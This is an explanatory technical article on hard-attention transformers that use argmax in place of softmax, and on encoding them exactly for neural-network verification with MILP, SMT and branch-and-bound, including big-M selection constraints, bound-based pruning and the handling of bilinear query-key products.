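# Hard-attention transformers with argmax selection: how they are trained and exactly verified

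## Softmax attention, argmax attention and what exact verification asks

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, characters or other symbols), keeps one vector for each position, and updates those vectors layer by layer. Most of a layer works on each position separately, but attention carries information between positions. In a standard transformer, attention gives each position a weighted average of vectors from the whole sequence, with weights set by the softmax function. A hard-attention transformer uses an argmax instead, so each position receives only the vector of the highest-scoring position. Theorists adopted hard attention because it makes it easier to prove what transformers can compute. It also helps with verification, because an argmax is a choice among finitely many options, and the programs that prove properties of neural networks handle such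 choices far better than the exponentials in a softmax.

### Scores, weights and ties

An attention unit, or head, consists of three matrices, $Q$, $K$ and $V$. It multiplies the vector at position $i$ by $Q$ to get a query $q_i$, and the vector at every position $j$ by $K$ and $V$ to get a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The attention score $s_{ij}$ is the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$. Most implementations also divide it by the square root of the key's length, a step that Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, treats as optional and that the example below leaves out. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head returns the average of the values under those weights:

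$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

Take one query, (1, 2), and three tokens whose values are single numbers.

| Token | Key | Score | Softmax weight | Argmax weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.090 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.665 | 1 | 20 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.245 | 0 | 40 |

The softmax output is about 24.0, a blend of all three values. The argmax output is exactly 20, the value of token 2. If the score of token 3 rises from 2 to 2.5, the softmax output rises to about 26.2, while the argmax output stays at 20. It jumps to 40 only once token 3's score exceeds token 2's.

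Hard attention needs a rule for when several positions share the highest score. Unique-hard attention selects one of them, either always the leftmost or always the rightmost. Average-hard attention, sometimes called "saturated", averages their values with equal weight. In Bollig's example, the scores are (3, 7, 4, 7), so the second and fourth positions tie. Leftmost-hard attention produces the weights (0, 1, 0, 0) and average-hard attention produces (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5). Rightmost-hard attention would produce (0, 0, 0, 1). *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines all three. The three rules give the same weights when there is no tie, but *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) proved that the choice of rule affects which formal languages a transformer can recognise.

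### The verification question

Running a network on test examples can expose errors but cannot prove that there are none, as verification aims to do. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) defines the task using a network $f$, a bounded region $C$ of inputs and a property $P$ of the output. The verifier must show either that $P(f(x))$ holds for every $x$ in $C$ or that it fails for some $x$ in $C$. For an image classifier, $C$ might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount at each pixel, and $P$ might require the correct label to keep the highest output. Bollig lists other specifications, including that a loan decision must not depend on the applicant's gender and that a small network must agree with a larger one throughout a region.

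The running example of Bunel and colleagues is a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden ReLUs (rectified linear units), which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The hidden units compute $a = \max(x_1 + x_2, 0)$ and $b = \max(-x_1 - x_2, 0)$, and the output is $y = -a - b$. To prove that $y > -5$, a verifier searches for a counterexample, which must satisfy the input bounds, the network's equations and the negated property $y \le -5$. None exists, because $y$ equals $-|x_1 + x_2|$ and never drops below −4, so the property holds. For the stronger claim $y > -3$, the verifier would find a counterexample such as (2, 2), where the output is −4.

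A verifier is *sound* if its answers are always correct: it never reports a counterexample when none exists, or reports that none exists when one does (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023, *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*). This guarantee applies to the mathematical description of the network. Solvers often reason about real numbers, whereas hardware rounds. In the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) notes that some researchers take extra care to make their results hold for the floating-point implementation as well.

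Isac and colleagues call a verifier *complete* if it terminates on every query. Exact verification means using a verifier that is both sound and complete, so that, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a real counterexample. Incomplete verifiers give up that guarantee for speed. They replace the set of outputs that the network can produce with a larger and simpler set that contains it. If the larger set satisfies the property, so does the network. If it does not, the violation may lie only among the added outputs, and the verifier returns "unknown". *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) points out that a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some queries open, so the practical difference is a matter of degree, although a complete verifier can resolve more queries if given more time.

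### MILP, SMT and branch-and-bound

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) deals with linear constraints in which some variables range over the real numbers and others only over whole numbers. A ReLU fits into this format with a single 0–1 variable $\delta$. Suppose its input $x$ lies between a negative lower bound $l$ and a positive upper bound $u$, and call its output $z$. Tjeng and colleagues and Bunel and colleagues use the same constraints:

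$$z \ge 0, \quad z \ge x, \quad z \le u\,\delta, \quad z \le x - l(1-\delta), \quad \delta \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If $\delta = 0$, the first and third constraints force $z = 0$, and the second then requires $x \le 0$. If $\delta = 1$, the second and fourth force $z = x$, and the first requires $x \ge 0$. The encoding is exact because every solution is an input-output pair of the ReLU. Constraints that a 0–1 variable switches on or off using a large enough constant are called big-M constraints. Here the constants are $u$ and $-l$, which both equal 4 for each unit of the running example.

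Good bounds reduce the work because a ReLU whose input is positive throughout the region, or negative throughout it, needs no 0–1 variable. Tjeng and colleagues used this fact to verify properties of trained image networks that had more than 100,000 ReLUs but no attention. For one trained classifier of handwritten digits, also without attention, they found adversarial examples within a change of 0.1 per pixel for 4.38% of samples and proved the rest robust to changes of that size.

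A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) starts from a logical formula instead. In Bollig's notation, a ReLU with input $x$ and output $z$ becomes "either $x \le 0$ and $z = 0$, or $x > 0$ and $z = x$". The solver chooses one side of each alternative, checks the resulting linear constraints with a procedure for linear arithmetic, and backtracks if they contradict each other. Reluplex, an early solver made for neural networks, integrates the handling of ReLUs more closely with the arithmetic. *When to Trust AI* (2023), an overview of certification methods, describes it as an extension of the simplex algorithm, the standard method for linear programs, with rules for repairing violated ReLU relations. Tjeng and colleagues found that their MILP verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at computing the smallest change that fools a classifier.

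Branch-and-bound splits the verification problem into parts, either by cutting the input region or by fixing a ReLU as active or inactive, and quickly computes a lower bound on the output in each part. It discards any part whose bound rules out a counterexample and splits the others again. In the running example, bounding each ReLU on its own gives $0 \le a \le 4$ and $0 \le b \le 4$, hence only $y \ge -8$, which is too weak to prove $y > -5$. Splitting on the first ReLU gives a tighter bound. If it is active, $x_1 + x_2$ is at least 0, so $b = 0$ and $y \ge -4$. If it is inactive, $a = 0$ and again $y \ge -4$, so one split completes the proof. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet, another SMT-based verifier, are special cases of this scheme, so the families of verifiers overlap.

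The number of cases can still double with each ReLU that could be either active or inactive. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known algorithm needs exponential time on the worst instances.

### What softmax obstructs and argmax removes

The encodings above depend on the network being piecewise linear: the input region divides into finitely many flat-sided pieces, and on each piece the output is a linear function of the input, up to a constant. Softmax breaks this in two places. In the three-token example, the weight of token 2 has to satisfy

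$$\alpha_2 \,(e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + e^{s_3}) = e^{s_2}.$$

No finite set of linear pieces can exactly represent the exponentials in softmax. Because all the weights share a denominator, each weight depends on every score, and writing the division as a constraint multiplies the weight by a sum of other unknowns. The head then multiplies each weight by a value that also varies with the input. A verifier can put linear bounds on these expressions and tighten them by splitting the input region, but the bounds never match the function exactly.

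The obstacle is also theoretical. Isac and colleagues studied networks that combine ReLUs with sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. They proved that an algorithm for exactly verifying all such networks exists if and only if there is an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers in terms of addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Whether the second algorithm exists is Tarski's exponential function problem, which has been open since the 1950s. The theorem does not cover attention, but it is closely related, because a softmax over two positions is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. It also does not show that exact verification is impossible for networks with exponentials. Isac and colleagues say only that they know of no algorithm that is guaranteed to finish with a correct answer. They also point out that finding the extreme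 outputs of such networks becomes NP-complete once a small error is acceptable. There is therefore less reason to give up softmax when a numerical tolerance is acceptable than when the answer must be exact.

Argmax removes both the exponentials and the denominator. Under unique-hard attention, a query over $n$ positions has $n$ possible outcomes. In the example, argmax selects token 2 and outputs $v_2$ if $s_2$ is at least as large as $s_1$ and $s_3$ (the tie rule decides whether "at least" or "strictly"). A solver has to represent a few comparisons and a copy, much like the two phases of a ReLU. Tjeng and colleagues had already encoded the maximum of several numbers, a common operation in image networks, with one 0–1 variable per candidate and the condition that these variables add up to 1.

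Two difficulties remain inside attention. The score is a product of a query and a key, which both normally depend on the input, so comparing two scores generally gives a quadratic constraint rather than a linear one. Small changes to the scores also do not change the argmax output, as the constant 20 in the example illustrates, so training gets no useful gradient through the scores. Outside attention, layer normalisation divides each vector by a measure of its spread, and this operation is not piecewise linear either. Yang and colleagues leave layer normalisation out of their theoretical model, and Bollig makes it optional.

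Work on verifying transformers of any kind is also scarce. Bollig cites two robustness studies as exceptions and says general positive decidability results have yet to be explored.

### Hard attention and merely sharp attention

A softmax can come very close to an argmax. Dividing the scores by a temperature below 1 before the softmax widens the differences between them. At a temperature of 0.1, the scores 1, 3 and 2 become 10, 30 and 20, token 2 gets a weight of about 0.99995, and the output is about 20.0009. This attention is sharp but not hard because, as Yang and colleagues note, a softmax weight is never exactly 0 unless a mask excludes the position, and never exactly 1 unless there is only one position. The formula still contains all the exponentials, so exact verification is no easier. For that purpose, a model has hard attention only if it computes the argmax at inference.

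If an argmax replaces the softmax only in the proof, the proof covers a different function from the one deployed. How much the two functions' outputs differ depends on the score margin, the gap between the highest score and the next. Yang and colleagues proved that if the scores fall by at least $\gamma$ with every step away from the top position, the hard and soft outputs differ by at most $4e^{-\gamma}$ times the largest absolute value. For the three tokens at temperature 1, $\gamma$ is 1 and the bound is about 59, which is too loose to be useful because the true difference is 4. At temperature 0.1, $\gamma$ is 10 and the bound is about 0.007, compared with a true difference of 0.0009.

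That helps for one input, but a verifier has to cover a region of inputs, and the margin may shrink to zero somewhere in that region. When two positions tie for the top score, softmax gives them equal weight at every temperature, while unique-hard attention selects one and ignores the other. Transferring a proof from the hard model to the soft one would require a lower bound on the margin across the whole region, and finding that bound is itself a verification problem. Accuracy measured with sharp softmax weights also may not carry over to the argmax model, which has to be tested separately.

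## Encoding the argmax choice with binary selection variables

An exact encoding of unique-hard attention makes each attention weight a binary variable for the solver to determine. The constraints must force the weight to be 1 at the highest-scoring position and 0 elsewhere, and the output to equal that position's value.

### From scores to a choice

Take one query and $n$ positions, and suppose that each score $s_j$ lies between known bounds $l_j$ and $u_j$. How the scores depend on the input does not matter yet. Each position gets a selection variable $z_j \in \{0,1\}$, and the selection variables must add up to 1. The pairwise form of the encoding then compares every position with every other:

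$$s_j \ge s_k - (u_k - l_j)(1 - z_j) \quad \text{for all } k \ne j.$$

If $z_j = 1$, the last term vanishes and $s_j$ must be at least as large as every other score. If $z_j = 0$, the right-hand side becomes $s_k - u_k + l_j$, which is at most $l_j$, so the constraint holds whatever the scores are. Given only the bounds, $u_k - l_j$ is the smallest safe constant, because $s_k$ might be at its upper bound while $s_j$ is at its lower bound.

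The pairwise form needs $n(n-1)$ inequalities. A shorter form introduces a continuous variable $m$ for the highest score, and writes $u_{\max}$ for the largest of the upper bounds:

$$m \ge s_j, \qquad m \le s_j + (u_{\max} - l_j)(1 - z_j) \quad \text{for all } j.$$

The first constraint requires $m$ to be at least as large as every score, and the second requires it to be no larger than the score of the selected position, so both can hold only if that position has the maximum score. For the scores 1, 3 and 2, selecting position 2 gives $m = 3$. Selecting position 1 is infeasible because $m$ would have to be at least 3 and at most 1. When two positions tie for the maximum, both forms allow either one to be selected, and a fixed tie rule needs further constraints.

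With 16 positions, the pairwise form has 240 inequalities per query and the $m$-form has 32. The $m$-form has looser constants, since eliminating $m$ gives the pairwise constraints with $u_{\max}$ in place of every $u_k$. Both forms allow exactly the same choices when every $z_j$ is 0 or 1. However, a MILP solver first solves the *linear relaxation*, in which each $z_j$ may take any value between 0 and 1, and branches only if the answer is not good enough. The pairwise relaxation is always at least as tight as that of the $m$-form, and the two are equally tight if all the upper bounds are equal.

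Tjeng and colleagues published essentially the $m$-form as their encoding of the max function. Their constant for position $j$ uses the largest upper bound among the other positions, which is safe because one of them must supply the maximum when $z_j = 0$. If position 1 can score up to 10, the others can score at most 1, and all lower bounds are 0, the constant for position 1 falls from 10 to 1. In an image network, the maximum is the output and the 0–1 variables only help encode it, whereas an attention head discards $m$ and its output depends on those variables. This difference matters for the tighter formulations below.

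The size of the constants can affect how fast a verifier runs. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes the ReLU encoding with separate lower and upper bounds as fundamentally the same as an earlier one, which uses the larger of the two magnitudes on both sides and so has slightly worse bounds. But after switching off parts of their verifier one at a time, Tjeng and colleagues expected it to run several orders of magnitude faster than three earlier verifiers that did not use separate bounds.

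### Copying the selected value

The head's output is $o = \sum_j z_j v_j$. If the values are constants, this is already linear. Usually $v_j$ depends on the input, so each term multiplies two unknowns, but a product with a 0–1 variable has an exact linear form. Suppose that $v_j$ is a single number between $a_j$ and $b_j$, and write $a_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$ for the smallest lower and largest upper bound over all positions. Then two big-M constraints per position are enough:

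$$o \le v_j + (b_{\max} - a_j)(1 - z_j), \qquad o \ge v_j - (b_j - a_{\min})(1 - z_j).$$

For the selected position, the two constraints together force $o = v_j$. For the others, they allow every value that the output could take.

A second version gives each product its own variable $w_j$, which stands for $z_j v_j$, and sets $o = \sum_j w_j$:

$$a_j z_j \le w_j \le b_j z_j, \qquad v_j - b_j(1 - z_j) \le w_j \le v_j - a_j(1 - z_j).$$

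The first pair forces $w_j = 0$ when $z_j = 0$, and the second pair forces $w_j = v_j$ when $z_j = 1$. Summing these inequalities over the positions gives the shorter version, so the longer version's relaxation is at least as tight. The longer version needs $n$ more continuous variables and twice as many inequalities. When values are vectors, either version is repeated for each coordinate, but all coordinates share the same selection variables.

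This step distinguishes hard attention from other piecewise-linear replacements for softmax. Sparsemax, for example, finds the closest point to the score vector among all vectors of non-negative weights that add up to 1, so its weights are piecewise linear in the scores. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) points out that standard sparsemax attention still multiplies queries by keys and weights by values. A sparsemax weight can be any number between 0 and 1, so no finite set of big-M constraints reproduces its product with a varying value. Binary selection variables allow linear constraints to encode that product exactly, which leaves only the product of queries and keys nonlinear.

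### Variable counts for a whole network

A network with $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer and $n$ tokens has $L \cdot H \cdot n$ queries, and each needs $n$ selection variables. That makes $L \cdot H \cdot n^2$ in total. For two layers, four heads and 16 tokens:

| | Per query | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Selection variables | 16 | 2,048 |
| Inequalities, pairwise form | 240 | 30,720 |
| Inequalities, $m$-form | 32 | 4,096 |
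| Inequalities for copying, per value coordinate (shorter version) | 32 | 4,096 |

Doubling the sequence to 32 tokens raises the number of selection variables to 8,192. If each position may attend only to itself and earlier positions, as in most language models, the 16-token network needs 1,088. Each ReLU in the rest of the network adds at most one 0–1 variable.

If the 2,048 binary variables were independent, they would have $2^{2048}$ combinations. Requiring each query's selection variables to add up to 1 reduces this to $16^{128}$, or $2^{512}$, because each of the 128 queries must select exactly one of 16 positions. That is still far too many to enumerate, so whether verification is practical depends on how many combinations the solver can rule out without checking each one.

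In ReLU networks, the number of ReLUs alone is a poor predictor of solving time. In *Speed vs. Guarantees* (2025), an article from the optimisation software maker GAMS, a MILP solver searched for a small change to one handwritten digit that would fool each of 30 classifiers. The solver finished on every network with 150 ReLUs or fewer, but reached the 4,000-second time limit on all seven networks with 160 or more. Yet Tjeng and colleagues verified a network of more than 100,000 ReLUs in an average of 15 seconds per image. That network had been trained for robustness, and the bounds left an average of only about 1,900 ReLUs undecided. Neither experiment involved attention. For selection variables, the figure comparable to the number of undecided ReLUs is the number of positions that could still be the argmax.

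### Removing positions that cannot win

If $u_j < l_k$ for some other position $k$, then position $j$ always scores lower than $k$, so the encoder can set $z_j = 0$ and delete the position's constraints. The encoder only needs to compare each upper bound with the largest lower bound. If one position remains, attention always copies from that position and the query needs no selection variables. If two remain, one variable is enough, because the second is 1 minus the first. If three positions per query remained on average in the network above, the 2,048 variables would drop to 384.

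A head's output must lie between the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound of the surviving values, so pruning a position with an extreme value narrows the output's range. The next layer's scores then have narrower bounds too, which may allow more pruning there.

Good bounds take time to compute, so Tjeng and colleagues compute them only where they might help. Their procedure for a maximum starts with interval arithmetic, which derives the range of a quantity from the ranges of its inputs. It removes every candidate whose upper bound is below the largest lower bound found for any candidate. For the remaining candidates, it uses slower methods, starting with a linear program that relaxes all 0–1 variables and then, if necessary, solving the full MILP for that one quantity. The MILP solver can be stopped early because the best bound it has proved by then is still valid.

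They applied the same test to the outputs of digit classifiers, ruling out labels that could not have the highest score. In two classifiers with the same architecture but different training methods, the bounds eliminated an average of 6.57 and 3.14 labels, and verification took 3.5 and 136 seconds per image, respectively. The second classifier also had more than four times as many undecided ReLUs, so the number of eliminated labels alone does not explain the difference in verification time.

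### A three-position example

Comparing bounds can miss a position that never wins. Let the input $x$ range from 0 to 1, and let a query have three positions:

| Position | Score | Score bounds | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x$ | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 2 | $1 - x$ | 0 to 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.2 | 5 |

The output can exceed 3 only if position 3 is selected, since no other position has a large enough value. The interval test cannot rule out position 3, because its score of 0.2 is above the lower bounds of both other scores. Better bounds would not help, because the bounds in the table are already exact. Both $x$ and $1 - x$ can reach 0, but not at the same time. One of them is always at least 0.5, so position 3 is never selected and the output cannot exceed 3.

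In the $m$-form, $u_{\max} = 1$ and the constraints are

$$m \ge x, \quad m \ge 1 - x, \quad m \ge 0.2,$$
$$m \le x + (1 - z_1), \quad m \le 1 - x + (1 - z_2), \quad m \le 0.2 + 0.8(1 - z_3).$$

The solver maximises the output $2z_2 + 5z_3$. In the relaxation, the first two constraints imply $m \ge 0.5$, and the last one then gives $z_3 \le 0.625$. The best relaxed solution is $x = 0.5$, $m = 0.5$, $z_1 = 0$, $z_2 = 0.375$ and $z_3 = 0.625$, with an output of $0.75 + 3.125 = 3.875$. No actual input produces this output, because it blends two values, which hard attention never does. But the bound is above 3, so the relaxation cannot settle the question.

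The solver therefore branches on $z_3$. If $z_3 = 1$, then $m$ must be at most 0.2 and at least 0.5, which is impossible. If $z_3 = 0$, the output is $2z_2$, which is at most 2 and equals 2 at $x = 0$. Branching once therefore proves that the true maximum is 2. The pairwise form gives the same relaxed bound of 3.875 and needs the same branching step.

### Tighter formulations

The relaxation is weak because big-M constraints use each score's range and ignore the input that the scores share. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues studied this weakness for ReLUs and maxima in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018). In one of their examples, a ReLU receives $x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the true output is 0. The tightest convex relaxation allows only 0 there, but the big-M relaxation also allows 0.25.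 For a ReLU with more inputs, the error can be arbitrarily large.

Their paper also contains a test that catches position 3. For each candidate $k$, a linear program looks for the input at which $k$ beats its strongest rival by the largest margin $\Delta$:

$$\max_{x,\,\Delta} \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta \le s_k(x) - s_j(x) \ \text{ for all } j \ne k.$$

For position 3, the constraints are $\Delta \le 0.2 - x$ and $\Delta \le x - 0.8$. $\Delta$ is largest at $x = 0.5$, where it equals $-0.3$. The position always loses by at least 0.3, so the encoder can delete it before the main search begins, and the bound drops to 2 without branching. A result of exactly 0 would mean that the position can tie but never win outright. Deleting it then wouldn't change the maximum score, but it could change the attention output, because a tie rule might select that position.

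In the 16-token network, this test requires solving up to 2,048 linear programs, one for each query and position. A faster variant minimises $m$ once per query, subject only to $m \ge s_j$, and deletes every position whose upper bound is below the result. Here the minimum is 0.5 and position 3 has an upper bound of 0.2, so the variant also deletes position 3, but it can miss other positions that the full test removes. Both tests assume that the scores are linear in the program's variables. If they are not, a linear relaxation of the scores keeps the tests safe but makes them weaker.

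Anderson and colleagues also tighten the constants by bounding the difference between two scores directly, instead of subtracting one score's lower bound from the other's upper bound. Suppose $s_1 = 10x$ and $s_2 = 9x + 0.5$, again with $x$ between 0 and 1. Separate bounds give a constant of 9.5 in both directions, but the scores never differ by more than 0.5, so a constant of 0.5 is enough.

They distinguish two grades of formulation. A formulation is *sharp* if its relaxation allows no more combinations of input and output than the tightest convex relaxation does. It is *ideal* if it is sharp and its 0–1 variables take whole-number values at every corner of the relaxation. The distinction matters more for attention than for a maximum, because a sharp formulation of the maximum guarantees tight bounds on $m$, but attention's output depends on $z$. In the three-position example, their sharp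 constraints for a maximum still leave the bound at 3.875.

Their ideal formulation removes the gap. It splits $x$ into one part for each position, and the part for position $k$ must equal $z_k$ times an input at which position $k$ wins. Position 3 would win only at an input that is both at most 0.2 and at least 0.8, so its part of $x$ must be at most $0.2z_3$ and at least $0.8z_3$, which is possible only if $z_3 = 0$. The relaxation now gives exactly 2. But the formulation is larger, because each query needs a copy of the input variables for every position.

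The larger formulation can be faster or slower to solve than plain big-M constraints, depending on the network. Anderson and colleagues ran 100 robustness problems on each of two digit classifiers with 692 ReLUs and no attention. On the first, the ideal formulation with copied inputs averaged 890 seconds, against 1,233 for big-M. On the second, trained with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, it averaged 1,120 seconds, against 435 for big-M. A third method starts with the big-M constraints, solves the relaxation, and adds only those inequalities from an ideal formulation that the relaxed solution violates. It was faster than both, taking 174 seconds on the first classifier and 9 on the second. *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization* (2022) extends this work with strong formulations for other piecewise-linear activations. For a maximum of more than two functions,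 the inequalities that Anderson and colleagues add in the third method guarantee only sharpness, so the gains on ReLUs may not carry over to argmax attention.

### The same constraints in an SMT solver

An SMT solver can take the choice in its logical form. With leftmost selection, three positions become one nested if-then-else expression:

$$o = \text{if } (s_1 \ge s_2 \text{ and } s_1 \ge s_3) \text{ then } v_1 \text{ else } (\text{if } s_2 \ge s_3 \text{ then } v_2 \text{ else } v_3).$$

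Alternatively, the selection variables can stay Boolean, with exactly one true. Each $z_j$ then implies that $s_j \ge s_k$ for every $k$ and that $o = v_j$. Z3, a widely used SMT solver, accepts both forms. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) uses Z3's if-then-else operator to translate the branches of Python control programs, which contain no attention. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) applies Z3 to trained hard-attention models that an existing framework had translated into logical constraints.

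Neither logical form contains a big-M constant if the solver branches on the conditions directly, without first converting them to linear constraints. This is most useful when a score has no finite bound or only a very loose one. Large constants also cause numerical errors in floating-point MILP solvers. If the constant is one million and the solver accepts 0.99999 as equal to 1, a constraint that should hold exactly can be violated by up to 10.

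For the three-position example, the solver receives the negated property $o > 3$. Positions 1 and 2 have values 0 and 2, so neither can satisfy it. Selecting position 3 would require $x \le 0.2$ and $1 - x \le 0.2$, which contradict each other. The original property therefore holds, and the proof uses no bounds on the scores.

Without constants, though, a solver also has no linear relaxation that links the choice to the scores, and so no early estimate of how large the output can be. In a network with 128 queries, it may have to fix many choices before it meets a contradiction. Planet, the SMT-based verifier, combines splitting with bounds. As Bunel and colleagues describe it, Planet can split a maximum by treating each candidate in turn as the largest, and between splits it uses a linear relaxation with no 0–1 variables:

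$$m \ge s_j \ \text{ for all } j, \qquad m \le \sum_j (s_j - l_j) + \max_j l_j.$$

In the example, the upper limit on $m$ is 1.2, which is looser than the 1 that the score bounds already give. The relaxation also limits only the winning score and does not determine which position won, so an attention encoding would need separate bounds on the copied value. The lower limits are more useful because if the solver tries position 3 as the largest, $m$ would have to equal 0.2 and also be at least 0.5, which is impossible.

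## Query–key products: when the encoding is linear and when it is not

The selection constraints are linear in the scores, but the scores are usually not linear in the input. A score is the product of a query and a key, so it is *bilinear*, meaning it is linear in either one when the other is fixed. If both vary, the score is quadratic.

### Flat and curved boundaries

Suppose that every token is a single number, the query at position 1 is $x_1$, and the keys at positions 2 and 3 are $x_2$ and $x_3$. Position 2 scores at least as high as position 3 when $x_1x_2 \ge x_1x_3$, or

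$$x_1(x_2 - x_3) \ge 0.$$

Linear constraints alone cannot express the comparison $x_1 x_2 \ge x_1 x_3$. A list of linear inequalities describes a polyhedron, which contains the midpoint of any two of its points. At $x_3 = 0$, the comparison holds at $(x_1, x_2) = (3, 1)$ and $(-1, -3)$ but fails at their midpoint, $(1, -1)$, where $x_1 x_2 = -1$. Adding one 0–1 variable for the sign of $x_1$ fixes this example, because the solution set consists of two polyhedra, one where $x_1 \ge 0$ and $x_2 \ge x_3$ and one where $x_1 \le 0$ and $x_2 \le x_3$.

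That repair fails when the score has more terms. Suppose the query has a second coordinate fixed at 1, and the key's second coordinate is 0 at position 2 and 1 at position 3, as a position encoding might set it. Position 2 can now be selected only if $x_1(x_2 - x_3) \ge 1$. At $x_3 = 0$ and positive $x_1$, the boundary is the hyperbola $x_2 = 1/x_1$, which no finite set of flat-sided pieces can reproduce. If the two positions have different values, the output jumps along this curve. A hard-attention transformer on continuous inputs is therefore not piecewise linear in general.

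Hard attention is still simpler than some alternatives. *Attention is a smoothed cubic spline* (Lai, Lim and Liu, 2024) studies attention with a ReLU in place of softmax. Its output multiplies a query, a key and a value, so it is made of polynomial pieces of degree up to 3, and stacking layers can raise the degree further. In hard attention, the query–key product only determines which value the head copies. If the rest of the network uses only linear maps and ReLUs, every internal vector on each piece is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The scores are then at most quadratic on each piece, however deep the network is.

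Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proved that finding the worst-case output of a single softmax head is NP-hard even with only two tokens, when one of them is the query and each coordinate of both tokens varies within its own range. The proof keeps the values constant and makes the output increase with one bilinear score. It builds that score from a graph so that its maximum gives the largest number of edges that can run between two groups of nodes, which is NP-hard to compute. The argument appears to carry over to argmax, because if the rival score is a constant $\beta$, deciding whether the head can ever select the second token amounts to deciding whether the bilinear score can reach $\beta$.

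### When comparisons stay linear or finite

If the query is fixed, every score is linear in the token that supplies the key. This happens in the first layer when the query's own token lies outside the perturbed part of the input. It also happens when a head computes its query from the position alone. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) notes that position vectors add linear and constant terms to a score. With content vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, position vectors $p_i$ and $p_j$, and a matrix $M$ that combines the query and key matrices, the score is

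$$(x_i + p_i)^\top M (x_j + p_j) = x_i^\top M x_j + x_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M x_j + p_i^\top M p_j.$$

Only the term $x_i^\top M x_j$ multiplies two unknowns, and it disappears if either the query or the key ignores content. In later layers, this works only if the architecture keeps position separate from content, because an ordinary transformer mixes them.

A single argmax head with a fixed query is easy to verify over a region defined by linear inequalities. For each of the $n$ positions, one linear program finds the largest output among the inputs for which the head selects that position. The largest of these $n$ outputs is the exact worst case.

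When the inputs are discrete, there are finitely many possible query–key scores, even if the query varies. With a vocabulary of four symbols and no position information, the first layer has only 16 possible scores, which the encoder can compute in advance. The solver then needs only a ranking of the key symbols for each query symbol. Later layers are also finite under unique-hard attention. After one layer with a single head, the vector at a position depends on its own symbol and one copied symbol, so it has at most 16 possible values. There are at most 256 after two layers and 65,536 after three, so precomputed tables suit shallow networks.

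Networks that keep their internal variables one-hot, such as Transformer Programs, avoid these growing tables. If the query consists of 0–1 variables $t_a$ and the key of 0–1 variables $r_b$, the score is a weighted sum of products $t_a r_b$. A variable $w$ represents each product exactly under the constraints

$$w \le t_a, \quad w \le r_b, \quad w \ge t_a + r_b - 1, \quad w \ge 0.$$

Only one side needs to be discrete for the encoding to be linear. If the query is one-hot and the key is continuous, each term multiplies a 0–1 variable by a bounded number, and the constraints for copying a selected value apply unchanged. *Efficient and Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Methods for Training Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses such a linearisation to turn a nonlinear training problem into a MILP. It also notes that the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi accept these products directly.

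Continuous inputs are manageable if only one token varies. If 15 tokens in a sequence of 16 are fixed, 225 of the 256 scores in a first-layer head are constant, 30 are linear, and only the score of the varying token with itself is quadratic. In the second layer, other positions may have copied from the varying token, in which case many more products have two varying factors. A causal mask prevents this if the varying token is last, because no earlier position can attend to it. Each head then has at most one quadratic score, at any depth.

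### Splitting the range of a product

When queries and keys both vary continuously, the encoding becomes a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP), which allows products of variables in its constraints. A solver typically replaces each product $xy$ with a new variable $w$ and encloses it between planes. If $x$ lies between $l_x$ and $u_x$, and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$, these are

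$$w \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y, \qquad w \ge u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y,$$
$$w \le u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y, \qquad w \le l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y.$$

Verifiers that only propagate bounds use the same planes, but they usually pick one on each side. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) explains that carrying both planes on each side through the network would make the number of bounds grow exponentially. A MIQCP solver can keep all four planes as constraints.

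Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) state in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that the average gap between the product and any one of these planes is half the width of the $x$ range times half the width of the $y$ range. Halving one range therefore halves the average gap, and halving both cuts it to a quarter. *Spatial branching* reduces the gap by splitting the range of a continuous variable and computing new planes for each part.

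Take a query $x$ and a key $y$, both between 0 and 1, that always add up to 1. Position 2 has the score $xy$, and position 3 has a constant score of 0.3. Position 2 can never win, because $xy$ is at most 0.25. But the upper planes give only $w \le x$ and $w \le y$, which allow $w = 0.5$ at $x = y = 0.5$. The solver therefore splits at $x = 0.5$. If $x \le 0.5$, then $y \ge 0.5$, and one of the new planes is

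$$w \le 0.5x + 0.5y - 0.25 = 0.25.$$

The other half gives the same bound, so one split proves that position 3 always wins.

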